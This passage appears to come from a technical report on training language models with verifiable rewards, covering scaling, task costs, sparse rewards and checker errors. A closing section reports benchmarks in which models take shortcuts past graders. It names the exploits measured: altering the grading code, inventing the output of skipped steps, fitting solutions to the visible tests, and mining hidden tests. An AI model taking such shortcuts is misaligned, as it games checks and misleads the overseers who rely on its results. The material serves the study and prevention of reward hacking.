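R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours, the success rate is 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 4,000 and about 58% after 16,000, so the second fourfold increase in compute adds about half as much as the first.

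To test the formula, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Some choices raised the ceiling, A, such as calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers, which lifted it from 52% to 61%. Others mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. It made little difference whether the algorithm divided advantages by the standard deviation of each group, as GRPO does, by that of the whole batch, or not at all. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so someone relying on a small comparison can choose the wrong method.

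Beam's run used about 70 times as many GPU-hours as the longest run in this study, and it trained a much larger model on a wider range of tasks. The formula's success therefore does not show that anyone can predict the results of a run that size. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked beyond that collection. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps and fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both fits predicted results well in mathematics but less reliably in coding and planning. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. When the training also included code, progress slowed and the S-shaped curve did better.

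Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model where training shifts probability between reasoning strategies, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range. Over such a range they are often almost impossible to tell apart, so a developer who stops before the curve bends cannot learn much about the ceiling. The straight line must eventually fail, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

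### Is checking the bottleneck?

Once a check costs a fraction of a cent, it adds little to the total cost, and the main limit may be producing good tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI, at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training environments, and most of the discussion was about this difficulty. Typical prices were $200 to $2,000 per task. A simple copy of a website cost around $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000, although a single copy can support hundreds of tasks.

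The cost formula needs another term. If a task costs b to build and the developer uses it for k attempts, then

cost per attempt = g + c + b / k

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate the compute cost of training on one task. They assume that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which costs $7.50, and that each training run makes 64 attempts, which cost $480. Over five runs, the total is $2,400 for 320 attempts. Spread over those attempts, a task that costs $200 to $2,000 to build adds $0.63 to $6.25 per attempt. Building the task can therefore cost almost as much as the compute, while a 0.1-cent check remains negligible.

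The estimate comes from Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks and gains if laboratories pay more for them. Several of its assumptions are also high. The $15 was the public price of xAI's Grok 4, which may be well above the cost of running it. Mechanize saw 100,000 tokens in August 2025 and assumed another year of fivefold growth to reach 500,000. It also says that DeepSeek-R1 used 64 attempts per question, but the R1 paper reports 16, which would reduce the $2,400 to $600. At $7.50 per attempt, Beam's 100 million attempts would have cost $750 million, five times the monthly payment that Axios reports.

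Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to spend only $100 on a task that will consume $2,400 of compute, because a bad task wastes all that compute. This is reasonable for faults that show up only late in training, but less so for impossible tasks, most of which a developer can find with a few trial attempts. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% success rate has a 73% chance of solving a task at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

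Tasks still cost much less than compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The interviewees described quality control as the harder limit. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to make sure they do careful work and don't hand it to a language model.

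Much of that quality control concerns the checker. The interviewees most consistently demanded that a high reward mean the model had really solved the task, and one founder said reaching this standard takes many rounds of revision. Running a check is rarely the bottleneck, as the objection says, but skilled people still have to decide what counts as success. They do this once per task instead of once per attempt, so the saving depends on how many times the task is used. If an automatic checker costs $2,000 to build, it becomes cheaper than a human judge who costs $5 per attempt only after 400 attempts, more than the 320 in Mechanize's example. For a task the developer will use only a few hundred times, the main advantage of an expensive checker is speed.

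## Getting learning started when the agent never wins

An agent that fails every attempt has no wins to learn from, even if its tasks are well made and its results are easy to check. Random settings open the 20-switch lock only about once in a million attempts. If the lock clicked whenever someone put a switch in the correct position, a person guessing at random would need two tries per switch on average, or about 40 in all.

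On many real tasks, an agent can make many attempts without a single win. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a competition mathematics set.

### Recognising the problem in a run

The obvious sign that the agent never wins is an average reward that stays at zero. Easy tasks in the same run can raise the average and hide this, so the developer should also track how many groups consist entirely of failures, since GRPO learns nothing from those. The same paper describes a run in which the share of problems with no success in 16 attempts fell at first and then rose, while the share that the model solved every time kept growing. After about step 150, the model failed on some problems that it could solve before training,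 which the average reward alone would not have shown.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that types commands into a computer. *T1* warns against judging progress by the accuracy of the value function, whose predictions improved in trial runs while the agent's reward stayed flat. If every attempt fails, a value function that always predicts zero is perfectly accurate.

A faulty checker or an impossible task also keeps the reward constant. Yang and colleagues guard against this by accepting a generated task only if a reference solution passes its checks.

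When success is rare but possible, the simplest remedy is to make more attempts. If each attempt wins with probability p, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one win. That is about 300 attempts at a success rate of 1%, but about three million for the lock.

### Adding easier tasks

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, compared several remedies on a puzzle with adjustable difficulty. The model reads a list of connections that form a star, with branches running out from a centre, and must write out the path from the centre to the tip of a particular branch. The hard version has ten branches of length ten. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained with a variant of GRPO and five attempts per puzzle, never solved it.

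Two methods meant to provide denser rewards also failed. They score a step by having a model complete the answer several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then comparing the success rates. If every completion fails, every step scores zero. Prakash and Buvanesh tried generating the completions with stronger models that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard puzzles. More than half the steps then received a nonzero score, but the model being trained still failed and often began repeating characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the model being trained.

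Another method rewards the model for succeeding at least once in several attempts, which should encourage variety. It failed too, partly because large penalties for failed attempts made training unstable. All these methods worked on puzzles with three branches of length three, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

Replacing half the hard puzzles with easier ones that had five branches of length five solved the problem. The model learned from these first and eventually solved about 85% of the hard puzzles, with the same algorithm and a plain win-loss reward. A model trained only on the easier puzzles still solved about 65% of the hard ones. One plausible reason is that once a model can follow a branch without mistakes, picking a branch at random will solve a hard puzzle 10% of the time, and ordinary training can build on those wins.

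Some easy puzzles did not help. When the puzzles in the easier half had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When their branches had length two, it learned to look up the answer in the list. In both cases, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Mixing all four kinds of puzzle in equal shares worked, so the developer did not have to know in advance which ones would help. Such a mixture acts as a *curriculum*, a progression from easy tasks to hard ones, that nobody has to schedule.

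*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* warns that easy problems can instead hold back progress on hard ones. Training on any problem changes the same parameters, and problems the model already solves sometimes produce most of the updates. Those updates make its answers less varied, which lowers the chance of a first success on a problem it has not yet solved. The paper calls this *ray interference* and illustrates it with the run in which the number of unsolved problems rose again. That run alone cannot show that the easy problems caused the losses, because it included both easy and hard problems throughout.

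The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. The same procedure solves star puzzles of different sizes, whereas two competition problems may need unrelated ideas. In Prakash and Buvanesh's unsuccessful mixtures, the model also improved only on the easy half. Easy tasks seem to help when they teach something the hard tasks need, which a developer can test by measuring success on the hard tasks separately. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one small model on one kind of puzzle and leave open whether their remedy works in mathematics or programming.

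### Starting from a partial solution

If a hard task comes with a solution, the developer can make the task easier by giving away part of the solution. Suppose the developer sets the first 19 switches of the lock correctly. Random guessing then opens it in two attempts on average. Next, the developer sets only the first 18. The agent already knows the last switch, so it needs about two attempts to find the 19th. The agent can learn the whole combination this way in about 40 attempts, using only a win-loss reward.

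Privileged on-policy exploration (POPE) gives a language model the beginning of a human- or machine-written solution to a hard problem and asks it to continue. The aim is to teach skills that the model can use without a hint. POPE trains the model on the problem both with and without the hint. The hint should be just long enough for at least one of many attempts to succeed, because a longer one may leave too little for the model to learn.

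The model often restates the hint in its own reasoning before continuing. The paper suggests that this is why the skill transfers, since a successful attempt also reinforces writing those first steps. When tested without hints, models trained with POPE solved more of the hard problems than models trained in the ordinary way. Training the model to imitate the solutions directly worked less well, making its answers less varied and hardly raising the success rate. The paper attributes this to the difference between a concise written solution and the long reasoning a model needs to find one.

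### Partial credit from the checker

Some checkers can give partial credit for progress in a failed attempt. Unlike the step scores that Prakash and Buvanesh tested, this credit does not require any attempt to succeed.

Yang and colleagues used partial credit to train a 122-billion-parameter model on tasks that can take more than 300 commands. Each task has several separate checks, and the reward is the number passed divided by 20. Passing half the checks therefore earns 0.5 on a long task with 20 checks but 0.1 on a short task with four. The researchers chose this over the share of checks passed because they designed each check to represent roughly the same amount of work. As a result, fully solving a task with four checks, the median number, earns only 0.2, less than a failed attempt that passes five checks on a longer task.

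With partial credit, success on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computing tasks, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. In an earlier run with a win-loss reward, it rose from 43.8% to only 47.2%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison does not isolate the effect of partial credit, because the two runs also differed in their tasks, starting models and training techniques. The learning algorithm probably mattered too. A GRPO run with the same tasks and partial credit as the main run scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while the main run, which used PPO, had reached 56.2% after 10.

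To save time, the system also cancelled the slowest attempts (48 of 561 in one step). These tended to come from the hardest tasks, where partial credit should be most useful.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In one puzzle, FlowFree, the player fills a grid with paths that join dots of the same colour and do not cross.

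| Puzzle | Success before training | After training with a win-loss reward | After training with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

Partial credit made little difference in the maze, where the model already won often. In FlowFree, it tripled the success rate, but the model still failed on more than 90% of the puzzles.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the rarity of success, but that may not fully explain it. The model made 16 attempts at each puzzle, so if every FlowFree puzzle had a success rate of 2.4%, about a third of these groups of 16 would still contain a win. Perhaps the wins came mostly from a few easy puzzles.

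Partial credit also requires the designer to decide what counts as progress. In FlowFree, 35% of the reward was for leaving the original dots in place, which a video can do without drawing any paths. Such choices can let the model collect reward without solving the task.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding intermediate rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that cannot change which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to winning. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

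F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Over an attempt with T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The intermediate potentials cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, so the sum equals γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every attempt, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the attempt started but not on what the agent did. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of the policies stays the same.

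Suppose a robot starts five steps from a door, has 100 steps to reach it and earns 1 for getting there. If the designer adds 0.1 for each step towards the door, walking straight there earns 1.5. But pacing back and forth until time runs out earns 5, because 50 of the steps are towards the door. The designer can prevent this by instead rewarding changes in a potential equal to −0.1 times the distance to the door. With no discount, each step away then subtracts the same 0.1 that a step towards the door adds.

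Shaping with this guarantee doesn't help GRPO when every attempt in a group fails. In the lock, let the potential be the share of switches set correctly. Each correct switch earns 0.05 immediately, but if an attempt fails with 19 correct switches, the agent loses the 0.95 it has collected and its total is 0. GRPO compares only the totals, so a group of failures still gives it no signal. This kind of shaping can help an agent that learns from each step with a value function, because the 0.05 arrives before the value function has learned anything. The partial credit that Yang and colleagues used does affect the total, so it can distinguish between failed attempts, but it can also change which policy is best.

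An unprotected bonus can ruin training, as three of the 50 tested in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* did. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write the bonuses for solving school word problems. They added each one to a basic reward for correct answers and proper formatting, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps.

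| Bonus | What the model learned to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 43.8% |
| 5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, less for longer reasoning | Write almost no reasoning, then give an arbitrary number | 3.0% |
| 1 if the correct answer does not appear in the reasoning, −1 if it does | Avoid writing the correct number, then guess | 5.5% |
| 3 for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, −1 for any other length | Stop before finishing harder calculations | 9.4% |

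The length bonus in the last row changed which behaviour earned the most. The basic reward was 3 for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one, a difference of 4.5, while reasoning outside the limits reduced the reward by 4. Ignoring the smaller rewards for near misses, longer reasoning increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 4/4.5, or 89 percentage points.

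The bonus for brevity failed in another way. The model ended up giving short wrong answers, even though this was never the best policy because only correct answers earned the bonus. Ahmadi and colleagues think the large bonus for short reasoning dominated training before the model had learned to solve the problems. A bonus can therefore do harm without changing which policy is best, and the 1999 theorem does not rule out that kind of harm.

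Some unprotected bonuses worked well. The best one gave up to 3 points for splitting the reasoning into at least three lines, whether or not the reasoning was correct, and accuracy reached 64.9%. That figure may be slightly inflated, because the researchers ranked all 50 bonuses on the same test questions. When they combined five randomly chosen bonuses, including the one for brevity, accuracy fell to 2.4%.

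### Why first successes seem sudden

A model may fail at a task for a long time and then quickly master it. The formula in *Rate or Fate?* for the speed of improvement under GRPO, [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), where p is the success rate, predicts this pattern. By this formula, going from a success rate of 0.1% to 1% takes about four times as long as going from 10% to 90%. With only a few attempts per task, the slow part looks like no progress.

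Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for signs that a first success was near. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,024 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per step. They compared failures on problems the model later solved with failures on problems it did not. In the failures that came before a first success, the model's uncertainty in the first fifth of its answer was higher relative to its uncertainty over the whole answer. It still had several likely ways to begin, whereas on the other problems it narrowed to one sooner.

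Many of the first successes may have been luck. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeded. In one run, the model solved 120 training problems for the first time but failed 116 that it had solved before. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If the researchers tested such a problem twice, it would appear newly solved about a quarter of the time and newly failed about a quarter of the time, even if the model had learned nothing. On a separate set of very hard problems, however, the model gained 12 and lost about 5.

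The two runs they compared in detail also provide little support for using early uncertainty to predict how well a whole run will go. They regard the first run as better because it had 120 newly solved problems, compared with about 118 in the second. But the second run lost only about 103, so its net gain was 15 problems, while the first run's was 4.

When every attempt in a group fails, Zhu and colleagues get a training signal from the model's uncertainty early in each attempt. Their method penalizes failures more when this uncertainty is higher, on the theory that the model can more easily switch to another approach at those points. It solved more test problems than ordinary GRPO in the first 50 steps, but the two were similar later. With 256 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once rose by 10 percentage points on the 2024 AIME competition and 6.6 points on the 2025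 one, or about three and two more problems out of the 30 in each.

### Tasks that stay unlearned despite some wins

A first win does not guarantee learning. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained each model three times and counted only problems that met this definition in all three runs.

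| Model | Parameters | No success during training | Learned in all three runs | Unlearnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 23.5% | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 37.7% | 31.6% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 47.2% | 14.2% | 16.7% |

Having too few wins did not explain the difference. Chen and his co-authors adjusted every group to contain one correct answer and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier correct answers when necessary. The model then improved more slowly on the learnable problems and still did not improve on the unlearnable ones. The gap also remained when the researchers made 64 attempts at each unlearnable problem, removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, or trained directly on correct solutions from another model.

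Easier versions of the problems did not help much. The researchers had GPT-5 write similar problems and break the original ones into smaller steps. The model learned to solve the smaller problems but made little progress on the originals. Its reasoning on the unlearnable problems also remained poor after training on a curriculum of easier ones. These results support the view that easy tasks help only when the skills they teach transfer to the harder tasks.

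Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons why some problems were unlearnable. The parameter changes that would reinforce a correct answer to one of these problems had little in common with those for other problems, so progress on the others did not carry over. Many of the correct answers also came from faulty reasoning. In one example, the model gave the correct volume of a solid after confusing it with a square. Reinforcing such an answer does little to help the model succeed again.

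The researchers conclude that the problem comes from what the model learned before reinforcement learning. In two models with additional pretraining on reasoning data, the changes for hard problems were more similar to those for other problems, but the study did not test whether this made the unlearnable ones learnable. The experiments also covered only models with up to 3 billion parameters. For developers, the lesson is that a task can reach the 2–3% success rate that some task builders require and still teach the model nothing.

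### Tasks that the agent always solves

A group in which every attempt succeeds also gives no learning signal, and replacing solved tasks with harder ones takes more effort as models improve. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) instead make the solved tasks harder by starting the model partway through one of its own rare failures, so that it has to recover from a bad beginning. This is the reverse of POPE, which uses part of a correct solution to make a hard problem easier.

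A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 attempted each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH 128 times. It solved 2,455 of them every time, which left no failures to use. For each of the 2,147 problems it solved between 121 and 127 times, the researchers took one wrong answer and cut it off at nine different points. They kept the partial answer for which the model's success rate, when continuing from it, was closest to half. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training.

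| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 problems, as usual | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly always solved problems, as usual | 40.7% |
| The same 2,147 problems, starting from failures | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems that the model solved about half the time | 44.0% |

Starting from failures therefore worked about as well as collecting new problems of medium difficulty. The exact starting point mattered little. Choosing beginnings with a success rate near 25% or 75% gave averages of 44.2% and 43.9%, respectively. Cutting every wrong answer in half gave 44.3%, without the need to measure the success rate from each possible starting point.

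The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes in the early steps, but it benefited slightly less than the others from being given correct early steps. Adding the method to training on the 2,898 problems that the model solved less often raised accuracy only from 41.7% to 42.3%. Kim and colleagues suggest that simple mixing dilutes the benefit. When progress levelled off, they collected new failures from the improved model and trained on those, which raised accuracy further.

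## Checking that a recorded win is a real one

A first win on a hard task can get learning started, but it is also the win that is most likely to be a checker's mistake. Checkers accept some wrong answers, called *false positives*, and reject some right ones, called *false negatives*. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and n the share of right answers that it rejects. If the policy's true success rate is p, the average recorded reward is

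E[R] = (1 − n) · p + f · (1 − p) = f + (1 − f − n) · p

If a checker records 5% of failures as wins (f = 0.05) and 15% of successes as losses (n = 0.15), a rise in the true success rate from 20% to 60% appears as a rise from 21% to 53%.

### Errors that only weaken the signal

If the checker's mistakes are random, every wrong answer has the same chance f of passing and every right answer has the same chance n of failing. The constant f then raises the expected reward of every attempt equally, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts a baseline, leaving the true gradient multiplied by J = 1 − f − n.

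When J is above zero, training still improves the policy on average, but more slowly. At J = 0, the checker's verdict is unrelated to correctness, and below zero, training makes the policy worse. *Rate or Fate?* advises developers to estimate J early, because more compute cannot fix a run in which J is zero or negative.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. On the MATH-500 problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J (1 minus the two error rates) of 0.90. A language model acting as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

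Two checkers with the same J can require very different amounts of data. Take J = 0.3 and a model that solves 10% of its tasks. If all the errors are false negatives (n = 0.7), the checker records a win 3% of the time, and the variance of the reward is 0.03 · 0.97 = 0.029. If they are all false positives (f = 0.7), it records a win 73% of the time, and the variance is 0.197. The gradient is equally strong in both cases, so the second checker needs about seven times as many attempts for the same precision. If the model solves 90% of its tasks, the first checker is the one that needs about seven times as many.

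The survey cites a code-generation experiment that is consistent with this. The trained model scored 20.8 when the checker made no errors. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

### Why rare wins are the least reliable

A checker with a low false-positive rate can still record more false wins than real ones when the success rate is even lower. This table is for a hypothetical checker that accepts 2% of wrong answers and every right one.

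| True success rate | Recorded success rate | Share of recorded wins that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 15% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 95% |

A checker's errors are usually not random, because it is usually a program that gives the same answer the same verdict every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects on these grounds to experiments that reverse rewards at random. If errors are random, even the false wins in the bottom row only add noise, because they are spread over all kinds of wrong answer and their effects cancel on average.

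Suppose instead that the checker accepts any answer with a certain feature, such as a particular phrase. A share x of the model's attempts have the feature and are wrong, and the others succeed with probability p. The average reward is

E[R] = x + (1 − x) · p

If one parameter controls the log-odds of x and another controls the log-odds of p, the gradients are x(1 − x)(1 − p) for the feature and (1 − x)p(1 − p) for solving the task. When x and p are both 2%, both gradients are about 0.019. If x reaches 50% while p is still 2%, the gradient for the feature is 25 times the gradient for solving the task.

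This calculation also understates the advantage of exploiting the checker's errors over solving the tasks. A single phrase can earn the reward on every task, so training on any task reinforces it, while solving the tasks may take many separate skills. A checker that at first records 2% of failures as wins can therefore end up doing so for nearly all of them.

### What faulty checkers did to training

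Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. The experiments below come from studies that used different tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Checker's error | Score with the error | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed rewards on 40% of questions | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| Rejected right answers in unexpected formats or notation | 51.8% | 54.5% |
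| Accepted any answer with a certain opening | 64.3% | 85.6% |
| Accepted any answer containing a certain word | 0.6% | 85.6% |

In the first row, the rewards pushed the model, Qwen2.5-7B, in the right direction on 60% of the questions and in the wrong direction on 40%, so J was 0.2. The model started at 4.8%. When the split was 50-50, J was zero and the model learned nothing, which suggests that the rewards caused the improvement in the first row.

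Random errors harmed other models more. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. In another group of experiments, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of that drop may come from the training setup, which left out the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy.

The effect of reversed rewards also depends on whether the reversal covers a whole group of attempts or a single one. In one study, reversing up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of normal, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's formula probably explains the difference. If all eight attempts at a question fail and the checker reverses every verdict, the rewards are still equal, so every advantage is still zero. If it reverses just one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

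The last two rows show systematic errors. The damage depended on how often the model produced the feature at the start and how much extra reward the feature brought. When the checker accepted a feature only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

Similar failures happen with checkers that nobody deliberately broke. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the same stock heading. With another judge, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A developer who made only one run could easily have missed the problem.

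Some systematic errors do little harm because the model cannot learn to trigger them. Weak tests for short programs raised one model's training reward by 8.4 points while its accuracy on separate tests barely changed, and the false wins did not become more common over 800 steps.

An error in the answer key does more damage when the wrong answer is one the model often gives, because training then reinforces that mistake. If the key is an arbitrary number, no attempt matches it and the model learns nothing from the question. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested keys that were wrong answers the model often gives. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. The paper argues that earlier work found training more robust partly because many of the supposedly wrong keys were correct.

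False negatives can also change behaviour. In one experiment, the checker rejected right answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey found no training studies that examined checker errors on long agent tasks.

A rising test score also does not prove that the recorded wins are real. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, almost as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. The model had probably seen the test before. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this explains, but a benchmark released before the model is a poor way to validate a checker.

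### Reward hacking

A policy that learns to produce false positives is *reward hacking*, which means obtaining a high reward without doing what the designer intended. Similarly, in tests of finished models, NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. This definition also suits training, because the update depends on what the checker accepted, not on why the model wrote it.

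Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 models took such shortcuts when an honest solution was available. Working in an isolated computing environment, the models cleaned data, searched logs, sped up programs and reconstructed damaged records. A grader outside the environment recomputed the results, while a separate set of rules searched each model's activity for six types of exploit:

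- using answers found in files that are not part of the task
- altering the code or settings that measure the result
- skipping required steps and inventing their output
- satisfying a format or a proxy measure without doing the work
- fitting the solution to the visible tests
- disrupting the evaluation

Here are five of the models. The harder tasks took about twice as many steps to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts.

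| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models come closest to an experiment on what reinforcement learning does. They share an architecture and a pretraining run, so those cannot explain why R1-Zero's rate is 13.9% and V3's is 0.6%. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Without a result for their shared base model, we cannot tell whether reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's rate or the examples lowered V3's. Thaman therefore describes the link as an association, not a proven cause.

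The same pattern appears at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where the models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates, though those models differ in many other ways. The Claude 4.5 models were also trained with some reinforcement learning but took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, so this kind of training does not always lead to frequent hacking.

The smallest percentages, V3's reported rates of 0.4–0.8% per task family, call for some caution because they cannot be simple counts of steps. Each family has ten instances of six steps, so one exploit would be 1.7% of a model's 60 steps. The difference between the two DeepSeek models is much larger than this discrepancy, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for the other model.

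Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by protecting the grading files, restricting access to other files, varying intermediate results and verifying each step. Across all the models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Thaman did not retrain the models, so the changes removed opportunities for shortcuts but not whatever tendency the models had to take them.

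In 72% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning, the shortcut was explained in the reasoning, often as a sensible way to save time. A developer who looked for exploits only by reading the reasoning would have missed the other 28%.

These models are at least a year old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

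Models also differ in how easily they learn to exploit a flawed checker, so a checker that seems safe with one model may fail with another. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of deliberate weakness, and found that Qwen3 models learned to exploit them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. The group then trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for weaknesses, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each exploited about 35% of the problems. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited less than 5%.

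### How to audit a checker

The most direct test is to read a random sample of the recorded wins. If half of all recorded wins are false, a sample of five will include at least one false win 97% of the time. If a sample of 100 includes none, the true share of false wins is probably below 3%, since a sample of m wins with no false ones gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/m.

The same limit applies to any manual audit. Thaman read 50 runs in which the automatic rules had detected no exploit, and found none. That result is still consistent with exploits in up to 6% of such runs, which is about the average rate that the rules detected.

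Reading a few dozen attempts cannot cover a whole run, so the developer also needs a stricter check, such as a larger set of tests, to apply to a sample of attempts throughout training. The recorded success rate exceeds the true one by

gap = f · (1 − p) − n · p

If f stays at 5% and n is zero, the gap should shrink from 4 points to 2 as the true success rate rises from 20% to 60%. If the gap grows while the model seems to be improving, a larger share of the wrong answers is passing. Gupta and Joshi describe one study of logic puzzles in which the reward and the true score began to diverge at about step 250 and were 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale by step 500.

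EleutherAI tracked this gap by giving every problem both weak and secure checkers. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed. Reading the attempts on which the two checks disagree therefore helps to separate such bugs, which call for better tests, from shortcuts, which may spread to other tasks.

The stricter check gives an independent measurement only if it stays out of the reward. Using it often in training can reduce the damage. In the experiments with deliberate errors, switching to a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the rewarded feature.

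Before training, the developer can run the checker on answers known to be wrong, which should include empty answers, near misses and confident nonsense as well as ordinary mistakes. One checker in the survey accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. When used as a judge, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted very short or formulaic responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time.

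A persistent search finds more weaknesses than a fixed list does. On a sample of software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a program searched for incorrect repairs that would pass the tests. It found one for 18.4% of the tasks with a single attempt each, and for 28.5% when allowed repeated attempts, as a policy is in training.

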